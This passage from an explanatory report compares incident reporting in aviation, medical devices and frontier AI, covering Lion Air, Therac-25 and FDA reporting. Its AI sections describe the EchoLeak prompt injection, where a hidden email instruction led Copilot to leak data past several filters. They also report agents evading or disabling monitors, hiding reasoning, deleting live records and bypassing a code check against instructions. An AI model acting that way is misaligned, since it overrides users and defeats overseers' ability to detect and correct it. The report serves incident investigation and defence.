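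A fuller entry might not have led the engineer in Jakarta to the faulty sensor. The engineer worked from the troubleshooting procedure for the altitude message, did not complete a required leak test, and released the aircraft. KNKT found that the procedures for the two disagreement messages would not have exposed the faulty sensor. A different cockpit message would have pointed to it, but a software error had disabled that message on aircraft without an optional display.

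The captain also filed a report in the airline's electronic safety system. It included a better clue, that an automatic trim system was "running to the wrong direction", but still omitted the stick shaker and the switches. The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610 and crashed at about 6:32, killing all 189 people on board. The safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 8:30 that morning.

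Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* summarises the nine contributing factors in the final report, including the missing log entries and Boeing's design of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that 31 pages were also missing from the airline's October maintenance logs. After the crash, Lion Air told pilots to give a "full comprehensive description" of defects, according to Newshub (2018). That is a weak remedy on its own, since the captain may well have believed he had given one.

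In November 2018 the FAA warned other airlines with an emergency directive on how crews should respond if the same thing happened. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading and four automatic nose-down commands. According to KNKT's summary of the early findings, the crew used the cut-out switches but then could not adjust the tail by hand. The directive had addressed the pilots' response but left MCAS relying on one sensor. KNKT's final report on the earlier crash, which gave a full account of the design, came out seven months after the Ethiopian crash.

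### Looking beyond the last person involved

Investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to look for causes beyond the pilot's last action. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US naval aviation. It sorts human and organisational causes into four levels. The table illustrates these levels with examples from Lion Air, but the classification is not KNKT's own.

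| HFACS level | What it covers | Possible Lion Air example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; breaches of rules | The captain left the stick shaker out of the log |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | People's mental and physical state, teamwork, equipment and surroundings | He misunderstood how the symptoms were connected, after a noisy and stressful flight |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or planning; failure to correct a known problem | The aircraft kept flying despite faults on earlier flights |
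| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | No one acknowledged the safety report before the next flight |

Having to consider all four levels makes it harder for an analyst to stop at "pilot error", which explains about as little as "wrong output" does for an AI model. But the categories do not supply evidence, and two analysts can label the same omission differently.

The levels in HFACS describe the organisation operating the aircraft, so Boeing's choice to rely on one sensor has no obvious place in the table. Later versions for railways and mining added a level for outside factors. An AI version would need a similar level for the model's developer.

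### What the counts can't show

Analysts cannot calculate an accident or error rate from voluntary reports alone, because the reports don't show how many events went unreported or how many flights took place. Reports to ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is not evidence that flying became safer.

Smaller changes in the number of reports are harder to interpret. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that monthly submissions to a voluntary programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation might explain the fall. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, it called the decline over the year encouraging but said it would also check for "Reporting Fatigue".

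Incident counts are more useful when researchers can estimate how many incidents went unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that FAA systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came from one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Bird strikes are also easier to count than misunderstandings between pilots and controllers because they are much easier to recognise.

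Evidence that reporting has reduced accidents is mostly indirect. NASA credits ASRS with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and with a role in developing collision-avoidance systems. These benefits are plausible, but NASA is describing its own programme. Accidents have become rarer over the decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Cases like TWA 514, where one specific warning could have reached the people who needed it, are a stronger argument for sharing reports.

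### What AI lacks

An AI company could copy some of these aviation practices straight away. It could use fixed headings, mark missing information, keep facts separate from analysis and publish a reply to each recommendation. It could also have someone call the person who reported the incident while they still remember the details.

Other features of aviation reporting depend on equipment and institutions that AI does not have. Regulators require flight recorders on airliners, but AI agents have no standard recorder. An airline also knows that a report about a 737 MAX applies to its own 737 MAX. An organisation that uses an AI product can be less sure that a report about it applies to the version it uses, because the product can change while keeping the same name.

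AI also has no permanent, neutral investigator with a right of access like the one in Annex 13. According to Wei and Heim, companies cooperate with the US accident investigator partly because it has no regulatory power and partly because taking part gives them access to information. Outsiders who investigate an AI incident usually depend on what the developer agrees to show them.

The immunity that ASRS offers in exchange for reports would need changing as well. NASA takes its reports from individuals, and immunity appeals to pilots because they could lose their licences. AI engineers generally have no such licence, and fines and lawsuits tend to fall on their employers, so a safe harbour for AI developers would have to protect companies. De-identification would also be harder, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed report could reveal its source even without a name,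 whereas NASA can hide one pilot among thousands of reports a month.

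## What do medical reports record, and where have they fallen short?

When a medical device fails, its manufacturer usually investigates. In the United States, the manufacturer sends its findings to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. Hospitals investigate their own mistakes, often under rules that keep the findings confidential. Like device manufacturers, developers of AI models hold most of the evidence about their own products.

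### The FDA's device report

Manufacturers must report to the FDA when they learn that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*).

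The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires details of both the event and the device:

- **The event:** its date, what happened, how the device was involved, any conditions in the surroundings that may have mattered, relevant tests and the patient's medical history.
- **The device:** its brand, manufacturer, model, serial and lot numbers, and whether a health professional or a lay person was operating it.

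The device details also include the unique device identifier, a code on the label or packaging that lets a hospital check whether a report concerns a product it has in stock. AI products have no comparable identifier.

The manufacturer then adds its own evaluation. If it examined the returned device, it must summarise its findings. If it did not examine the device, *Title 21*, an older copy of the rule, requires it to explain why. This explanation works like the notes that air accident investigators add under empty headings, and it stops a company from skipping the analysis without saying so. The manufacturer also picks codes for its method, results and conclusions. A version of the form from the FDA (2009) has tick boxes for the remedy, such as recall, repair or relabelling.

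An earlier version from the FDA (2003) carries a notice that filing a report is not an admission that the product caused the event. This notice is weaker than a safe harbour, which is a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report against whoever filed it. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

### Confidential reports from hospitals

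Many medical mistakes involve no faulty device. For these, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, a shared set of definitions and questions. They cover incidents, which reached a patient but may have done no harm; near misses, which did not reach a patient; and unsafe conditions. General questions cover what happened, how badly it hurt the patient and what contributed to it. Further questions apply to particular kinds of event, such as falls, medication errors and problems with devices or health software.

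A hospital can send these reports to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Under a US law of 2005, reports and analyses prepared for such an organisation are privileged, so courts cannot demand them or admit them as evidence, with narrow exceptions, including for some criminal cases. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so a patient who sues can still find out what treatment they received. A hospital also cannot use the privilege to avoid filing a report that another law requires.

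This privilege is a closer model for AI developers than aviation's immunity for individual pilots, because it protects organisations. But it also keeps the most detailed analyses from patients, researchers and hospitals that use a different patient safety organisation.

England's health service has a single national reporting system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which replaced an older one in 2024. Staff can record incidents, poor outcomes, risks and examples of good care. Including good care is unusual, and an AI incident reporting system could similarly collect cases in which a safeguard worked. A national team looks through the records for new hazards and can send alerts to the whole health service.

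### Six overdoses from one machine

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Only eleven were in use, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no official body investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

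The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, it used magnets to spread a weak beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, it would burn the patient. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

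| Accident | What the hospital knew | What AECL told hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The patient felt burning, and a matching burn later appeared on her back | The fault that the hospital's physicist suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | The machine stopped five times showing "no dose", and the patient had a burn | Users should check the turntable by eye; its letter to US users did not mention an injury |
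| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | The patient had a striped burn that nobody could explain | An overdose was impossible, and there had apparently been no similar cases |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a very low dose | An overdose was impossible; AECL knew of no others; the cause might be electrical |
| Tyler, April 1986 | The same message appeared, and the operator remembered what she had typed | Users should disable one of the keys |
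| Yakima, January 1987 | The burn had stripes like those of a year earlier | Nine days later, detailed instructions for avoiding the problem |

The physicist in Marietta had asked whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, which was a very good guess at what had gone wrong. AECL later called these "rather odd questions" and told the FDA that it had received no report of an incident at the time. US rules then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report incidents, so the FDA did not hear of the case until after the accidents in Tyler.

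AECL's statement to Yakima that there were no similar cases was misleading, since it had sent an engineer to investigate the burn in Hamilton the previous summer. The Yakima staff even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also had reason to trust the machine because AECL had redesigned a switch it blamed for the Hamilton accident and claimed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But AECL could not reproduce the switch failure, and it told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". If the hospitals had seen that statement, they might have been slower to rule out the machine.

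### What was missing

Some of the evidence was gone before anyone knew they would need it. In Marietta, someone had turned off the feature that printed the treatment data. In Yakima, the staff threw away the trays that had shaped the beam before they realised the burn was abnormal.

The machine's messages were misleading. In Tyler it displayed a dose of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed its detectors. It also displayed the message "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst as he was getting up to fetch help.

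No log recorded what the operator of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had typed or how quickly. After the first accident in Tyler, engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault, so the hospital put it back into use. Four days later it injured another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat her steps until the error message came back.

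The operator had entered X-ray mode by mistake and then corrected it to electron mode. If an operator made that correction within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the magnets, the screen showed the new mode but the machine kept some settings from the old one. AECL could not reproduce this until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. A report that recorded only "the operator corrected the mode" would have left out the speed of the correction, which was the decisive detail. Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses.

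AECL then wrote to every user, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch as a temporary fix. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers, and gave no reason for disabling the key. Users who did not know that using the key could kill a patient had little reason to leave it taped up.

Meanwhile, users of the older Therac-20 had heard about Tyler informally. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, knew that his machine blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever new students practised on it. He found that their odd editing was triggering the same bug and that the separate hardware had been blocking the beam, so the blown fuses that had looked like a nuisance were near misses.

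### Why one repair was not enough

In June 1986 AECL proposed a repair for the Tyler bug, along with a new circuit that would shut off the beam independently of the software. The FDA said the plan lacked detail, and the two exchanged revisions for months. Hospitals still did not have the changes in January 1987, when a patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of 86. He died in April from complications related to the overdose.

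A different bug caused this accident. While an operator was preparing a treatment, the software kept adding one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment. Correcting the Tyler bug alone would not have prevented the accident, although an AECL manager told the FDA that the full package of changes would have. A report that lists a fix should therefore also give the date the fix reached users.

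The final repair plan included more than 20 software changes and several hardware protections. One was an independent sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985. Leveson and Turner argue that repairing each bug as it was found could not have made the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug". They point to the earlier removal of hardware protections, overconfidence in the software, poor engineering practices and AECL's lack of a procedure for following up reports. Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents.

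The hospitals did much to get the machine repaired. They formed a user group, and at its first meeting they complained about incomplete information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. In March 1987 the users, AECL and the regulators jointly reviewed all six accidents and, according to a Canadian official, agreed in one day on what to do. The users also wanted a printed log to help diagnose faults, but AECL replied that the machine did not have enough memory.

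### What MAUDE misses

Since 1990, US law has required hospitals themselves to report device problems. Shortly before that, government auditors estimated that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. Leveson and Turner quote the figure, but it is too old to describe reporting today.

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices, and measured how often the reports lacked basic information.

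| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be a mistake, since the counts in the same paper come to 65%, but either figure is well above 43%. It is less clear whether AI explains the difference. Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports, and one of them is a home blood glucose meter. Its customers often have no medical training, and some did not reply when the company asked for more details.

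Some of the labels are misleading too. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and the text of both indicates that the device was not to blame. One report classed as an injury involved a heart scan that wrongly appeared normal. The manufacturer traced this to a mistake by its analyst, not to the software. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert. Ranking products by the number of reports would put the glucose meter near the top and this system near the bottom.

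The same caution applies to comparisons between devices with and without AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or doctors may use them less or not notice when they are wrong.

Some AI errors cannot appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because an 80% chance leaves room for the patient to be healthy. The error is visible only across the group, and MAUDE has no place to report it. MAUDE also has no place to report that a device has become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the device's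 training data. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update and performance checks every three months if they have retrained a device or its conditions of use have changed.

Finer labels would also help. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports into the 27 main categories of an international coding scheme. One category covers all software problems, so at that level a coding error such as the Therac-25's faulty counter would get the same label as a badly trained AI model.

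### Why hospital investigations often change little

Hospitals in many countries use root cause analysis to investigate serious incidents. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, draw on earlier research to argue that it has not delivered the benefits hospitals need. They first criticise the name, which encourages people to look for a single cause. The investigation teams are usually local staff rather than trained investigators, and they face deadlines of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. They may stop at a cause that suits everyone, or leave out one that the hospital has no power to fix.

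In one case, a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

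Hospitals often fail to carry out even weak plans. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of recommended actions. Hospitals also tend to keep the lessons to themselves, so others repeat the mistake or design the same remedy from scratch. Some causes lie with a supplier. A hospital cannot redesign a confusing pump, for example, but the investigation may still make it responsible for the solution.

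The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) had already tried to deal with several of these problems. The "2" stands for "squared", because the foundation added a second A, for action. The guidance grades corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The table gives some of its examples and shows how the grades might apply to the pharmacy agent that tried to delete live records.

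| Strength | Examples for hospitals | Possible equivalent for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct connector; a simpler process | Remove the agent's access to the live database |
| Intermediate | Checklists; software alerts; two nurses calculating a dose independently | Alert an engineer whenever the agent opens the live database |
| Weaker | Training; new policies; warning labels; one person checking another's calculation | Add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to use only the test copy |

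Each investigation should produce at least one action from the top two grades. The lens hospital's plan would probably not have met this requirement, since training, policies and double checks are all in the lowest grade. The pharmacy's approval rule is a double check, so it is in the lowest grade too. Even a strong action can leave an underlying fault in place. Taping over a key on the Therac-25 physically prevented one mistake but did not fix the faulty counter.

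The foundation also wants each action to have one named person responsible for it and at least one measurement. If a hospital introduces a new hand gel, for example, it could watch 100 encounters with patients to see whether staff use it, and later check whether infections have fallen to find out whether the gel worked.

In the published research, most recommended actions are still weak. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a 2023 review of local investigations in health care, classed fewer than 7% of the recommendations it collected as strong or aimed at the system rather than at individuals. The review did not test whether hospitals that follow the RCA2 guidance do better.

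## Which information reveals why a frontier model failed?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, proposes a framework based partly on the aviation scheme HFACS, but with a separate category for the developer's choices. It also lists the records an investigator would need to check each suspected cause.

### Three kinds of cause

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation). In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an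 alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Both failures looked like strange answers to the public, but a company can edit a system prompt in minutes, while a fault in training may require a new version of the model.

Contextual factors are specific to a particular task or setting, and include the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent comes across. A customer support agent might give good advice when it can look up past orders, but only generic advice when the order system is rejecting further requests. An investigator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong with it.

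Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carried out the task. The framework divides them into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add subscription payments to a website. It might:

- overlook code that is already there (observation)
- fail to allow for subscriptions recurring (understanding)
- build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making)
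- leave out the code for handling errors (action)

The names come from cognitive science, but they describe visible flaws in behaviour and carry no assumption that a model thinks as people do.

Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, and the other two kinds of factor lead to them. Most incidents will involve more than one kind. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer can improve the filter on the agent's inputs, and the deployer can block the page.

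### Which records point to which cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* matches 18 kinds of information to the three kinds of cause. The table below groups them.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts; outside material the agent read | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
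| Chain of thought; answers and actions; times and other log details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and internal files | Yes | No | No |
| Version and settings; access to the model (mainly for re-runs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools: version, permissions, instructions, stored data, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

Some of the table's "no" entries are too strict. For example, it links user prompts only to contextual factors, but an investigator has to read the instruction to tell whether an agent misunderstood it. The table works better as a guide to where to start, since most conclusions about cause require comparing two or three records.

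Much of this information is sensitive, because prompts can contain personal details and documentation can contain trade secrets. The framework therefore separates what a report should include, what companies should keep, and what they should give investigators who ask.

| | In the report | Kept on file | Given on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers | More complete logs |
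| System | Links to published documentation; exact model and system version; settings that are not sensitive | Documentation of training, evaluation and safeguards; changes made in each version | That documentation and, if the incident is severe enough, the scaffolding code and access to the model |
| Tools | Name and version; what each tool can do and reach; how to use it; access requirements; user data it collects | What the agent did with the tool; what came back; how the agent got access; the tool's state before, during and after; errors | Details of the interaction that the logs don't show |

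This is a sensible compromise for a formal investigation, but an engineer at another company would see only the "in the report" column. She could learn from it which model and tools the agent used, but not what had changed in the latest version. She would see the agent's reasoning only if it had not been redacted.

### What METR would ask

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, lists on its *Updates* page a 28 July 2026 post titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* uses "propensity" to mean what a model will try to do. Misalignment is, roughly, behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended.

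The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the post's questions. Some concern the scope and character of the behaviour:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agent try to deceive people, or did several copies of a model work together?
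- Would it have done something worse in slightly different circumstances?

METR also asks about the root cause. It wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the cause.

A transcript records only what the agent did, so it cannot show whether the agent would have done something worse. METR therefore says investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, and be able to interview staff. Searching the training data with an AI classifier should be possible too, for example to find out how often similar episodes occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablations, in which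 the developer removes part of the training data and retrains the model to see what difference it makes.

An investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, so METR proposes it only for the most serious incidents and suggests narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. Investigators would need to be selective, since METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or review them in depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers one incident, at OpenAI.

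### Ten items of evidence

The framework and METR's questions overlap, and together they give ten items of evidence. Version, prompts, actions, chain of thought, tools and recent changes come mainly from the framework. METR's questions add more about safeguards, staff, recurrence and the remedy. Each item helps to distinguish explanations that would otherwise look the same.

| Evidence | Explanations it helps to separate |
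|---|---|
| 1. Model version and settings | A fault in one version, a fault in all of them, or an unusual setting |
| 2. Prompts and instructions | The agent broke a clear rule, followed an ambiguous one, or followed one that an attacker planted |
| 3. Time-stamped actions | The agent did the damage, or a person or another program did; one wrong step, or repeated attempts |
| 4. Chain of thought | The agent misread the situation, or its reasoning acknowledged the rule and it went ahead |
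| 5. Tools and permissions | The agent got past a barrier, or there was no barrier |
| 6. Safeguards in force and how the event was detected | A safeguard failed, was switched off, or never covered this case; a rare event, or one that people rarely notice |
| 7. Recent changes to training or deployment | An update introduced the fault, or a new use exposed an old one |
| 8. Staff decisions and earlier warnings | Nobody knew of the risk, or somebody knew and accepted it |
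| 9. How often the behaviour recurs when re-run | A freak event or a regular tendency; a real contributing factor or a coincidence |
| 10. The fix and the test of it | The fix removed a cause, or closed only one route to the same result |

In the pharmacy's case, the time-stamped actions would show that the agent read the settings file after the test copy failed to load. The agent may have been looking for a way to finish its task, or it may routinely read every file in the folder. The chain of thought might suggest which explanation is right, and re-running the task with a working test copy would help to check. If the agent still used the live password when the test copy loaded, the failed copy was not the trigger. Staff interviews would show whether an engineer had noticed the password in March and decided to deal with it later, which no log can show.

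Logs can be wrong. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* lists faulty or compromised logging, along with artefacts of training or deployment, among the possible explanations when a model seems to have evaded its monitors. If a monitoring tool crashed for ten minutes, the gap may look as if the agent had switched it off. Investigators could also mistake real tampering for a fault. In an October 2026 post, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. A report should therefore explain who or what produced each log and whether the agent could have altered it.

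### What the EchoLeak advisory leaves open

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get Copilot to leak private data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and told Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

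The flaw has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The copy in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes it in one sentence, as an AI command injection that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The version field contains only a dash. The copy also includes Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the US vulnerability database scored the same flaw 7.5. The data version of the record in GCVE, another catalogue, adds a general class of weakness, injection, and a tag showing that the product runs only on the supplier's servers.

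A reader can conclude from this that the weakness was in Microsoft's service, that it exposed information, and that an outsider could exploit it without an account. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and users did not need to do anything. This is adequate for an alert, because customers mainly need to know whether to act. Microsoft uses similar wording for later flaws. For example, its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also tells customers that they do not need to act.

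Most of what other companies know about EchoLeak comes from Aim Security, which discovered it. Aim's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, which is all the text the model is given, including the chat history. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in a paper also titled *EchoLeak*, use Aim's findings to show that several safeguards failed in sequence. A filter for suspicious instructions missed the email, a filter on Copilot's answers missed the link, and a restriction on outside websites had a gap. This is useful to anyone who builds an email assistant, because the attack would not have succeeded as demonstrated if any one of these safeguards had worked.

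They still can't tell why the model obeyed the email. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The right remedy depends on which happened. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside the company so that the model treats it as information, not instructions. That should help if Copilot couldn't tell the commands from the request. If it recognised the commands as malicious and still complied, labels would probably do less, and the developer would have to change the training or block the action in software.

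To choose between these possibilities, an investigator would need the model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts from several successful attacks and several failed ones. The attack's success rate would also help, because an attack that works once in a hundred emails is a different problem from one that nearly always works. The public sources also don't establish how well the repair covers variations on the attack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan would want Microsoft's documentation of its defences and the changes it made, to estimate how much risk remains.

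### Why a re-run produces a rate

A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and software usually picks at random among the likely options. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed starts the random sequence. The same agent with the same instruction may therefore delete a database in one run and ask for permission in the next. Therac-25 engineers failed to reproduce a fault because they did not know that fast typing triggered it. Investigators of an AI failure may be unable to reproduce it even if they copy every condition.

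Suppose the pharmacy's engineers restore that evening's files and run the task 20 times, and the agent tries to delete live records in three of the runs. The estimated rate is 15%, but with so few runs, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result (the 95% confidence interval) is about 5% to 36%. If the agent tries to delete live records in 30 of 200 runs, the estimate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to about 11% to 21%.

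They then add a sentence to the instruction: "If the test copy does not load, stop." In 20 more runs, the agent never touches the live database. This is only weak evidence that the new sentence fixed the problem. If it made no difference and three of the 40 runs were going to go wrong regardless, all three would fall in the same group of 20 about 23% of the time.

A rare fault can also go unseen in a small number of test runs. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, 20 runs will show no sign of it about 82% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 runs without misbehaviour to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, a model that handles 10,000 such tasks a day would cause about 100 incidents daily. The-statement "we could not reproduce the behaviour" is therefore much more useful when the report includes the number of runs and the conditions, and hard to interpret without them.

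Re-running also requires preparation before anything goes wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating alarming behaviour by AI models, says a re-run needs at least the full transcript and snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, such as websites, that have since changed. The post suggests that another language model could simulate the missing replies. However, the simulated service may differ from the real one in a detail that affected the agent's behaviour.

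### When the chain of thought misleads

An agent's chain of thought is often the quickest way to form a theory about why an incident happened. It may contain a false assumption or a plan to cheat. During tests at OpenAI, for example, a model's chain of thought showed that it planned to skip the checks on its own code. But a sentence that plausibly explains an action may have had little influence on it.

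Aditya and Gerson examined such a case in *Why did my model do that*, using Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. They asked the model to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the investors. Its reasoning and stated justifications included many motives at once, including ethics, the law and the protection of investors.

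Aditya and Gerson then changed one part of the material at a time. When they removed the ethical content, the rate fell to 35%, about three times the drop from any other single change. Yet ethics was not the most common of the model's stated reasons, so counting those reasons would have ranked the causes wrongly. The model gave a warning in 88% of runs when the email was going to the board but in only 23% when it was going to a regulator, a difference that a simple concern for ethics does not easily explain.

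No single change stopped the warnings. The rate came close to zero, at about 3%, only when Aditya and Gerson removed several factors together. An investigator who tests one factor at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters much, because the remaining factors can still produce the warnings. Aditya and Gerson also acknowledge that it can be hard to know what else has changed when a prompt is altered.

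Training can make the chain of thought less informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the undesirable behaviour. A report that quotes the chain of thought should therefore mention whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning. An explanation that a user requests afterwards, like the Replit agent's message about panicking, is even weaker evidence than the chain of thought.

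### Telling a mistake from a deliberate action

Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it treated the code as clutter that was slowing the program down, requiring approval for deletions might be enough. If it was trying to avoid oversight, it may also look for a way round the approval rule, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive controls. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls distinguishing such cases "model forensics". It classes a harmful action as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intent.

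Words such as "knew" are awkward for a language model, and the post acknowledges that a model may not have coherent, human-like motives. It treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different situations. Investigators can test for such a factor without settling what, if anything, the model experiences.

*Model Incrimination* (2026) uses a two-step method to find out why a model failed, according to its abstract. Researchers read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the model's environment to test each one. Because there is no known correct answer to check against, the paper relies on several independent experiments reaching the same conclusion.

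In one case in the post, Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, was asked to add an automatic check to a software project and save the work. The new check detected many existing errors in the project, so the model had to either fix them all or bypass the check to save its work. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the errors would take to fix.

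The investigators made predictions and tested them:

| If this were true | They would expect | They found |
|---|---|---|
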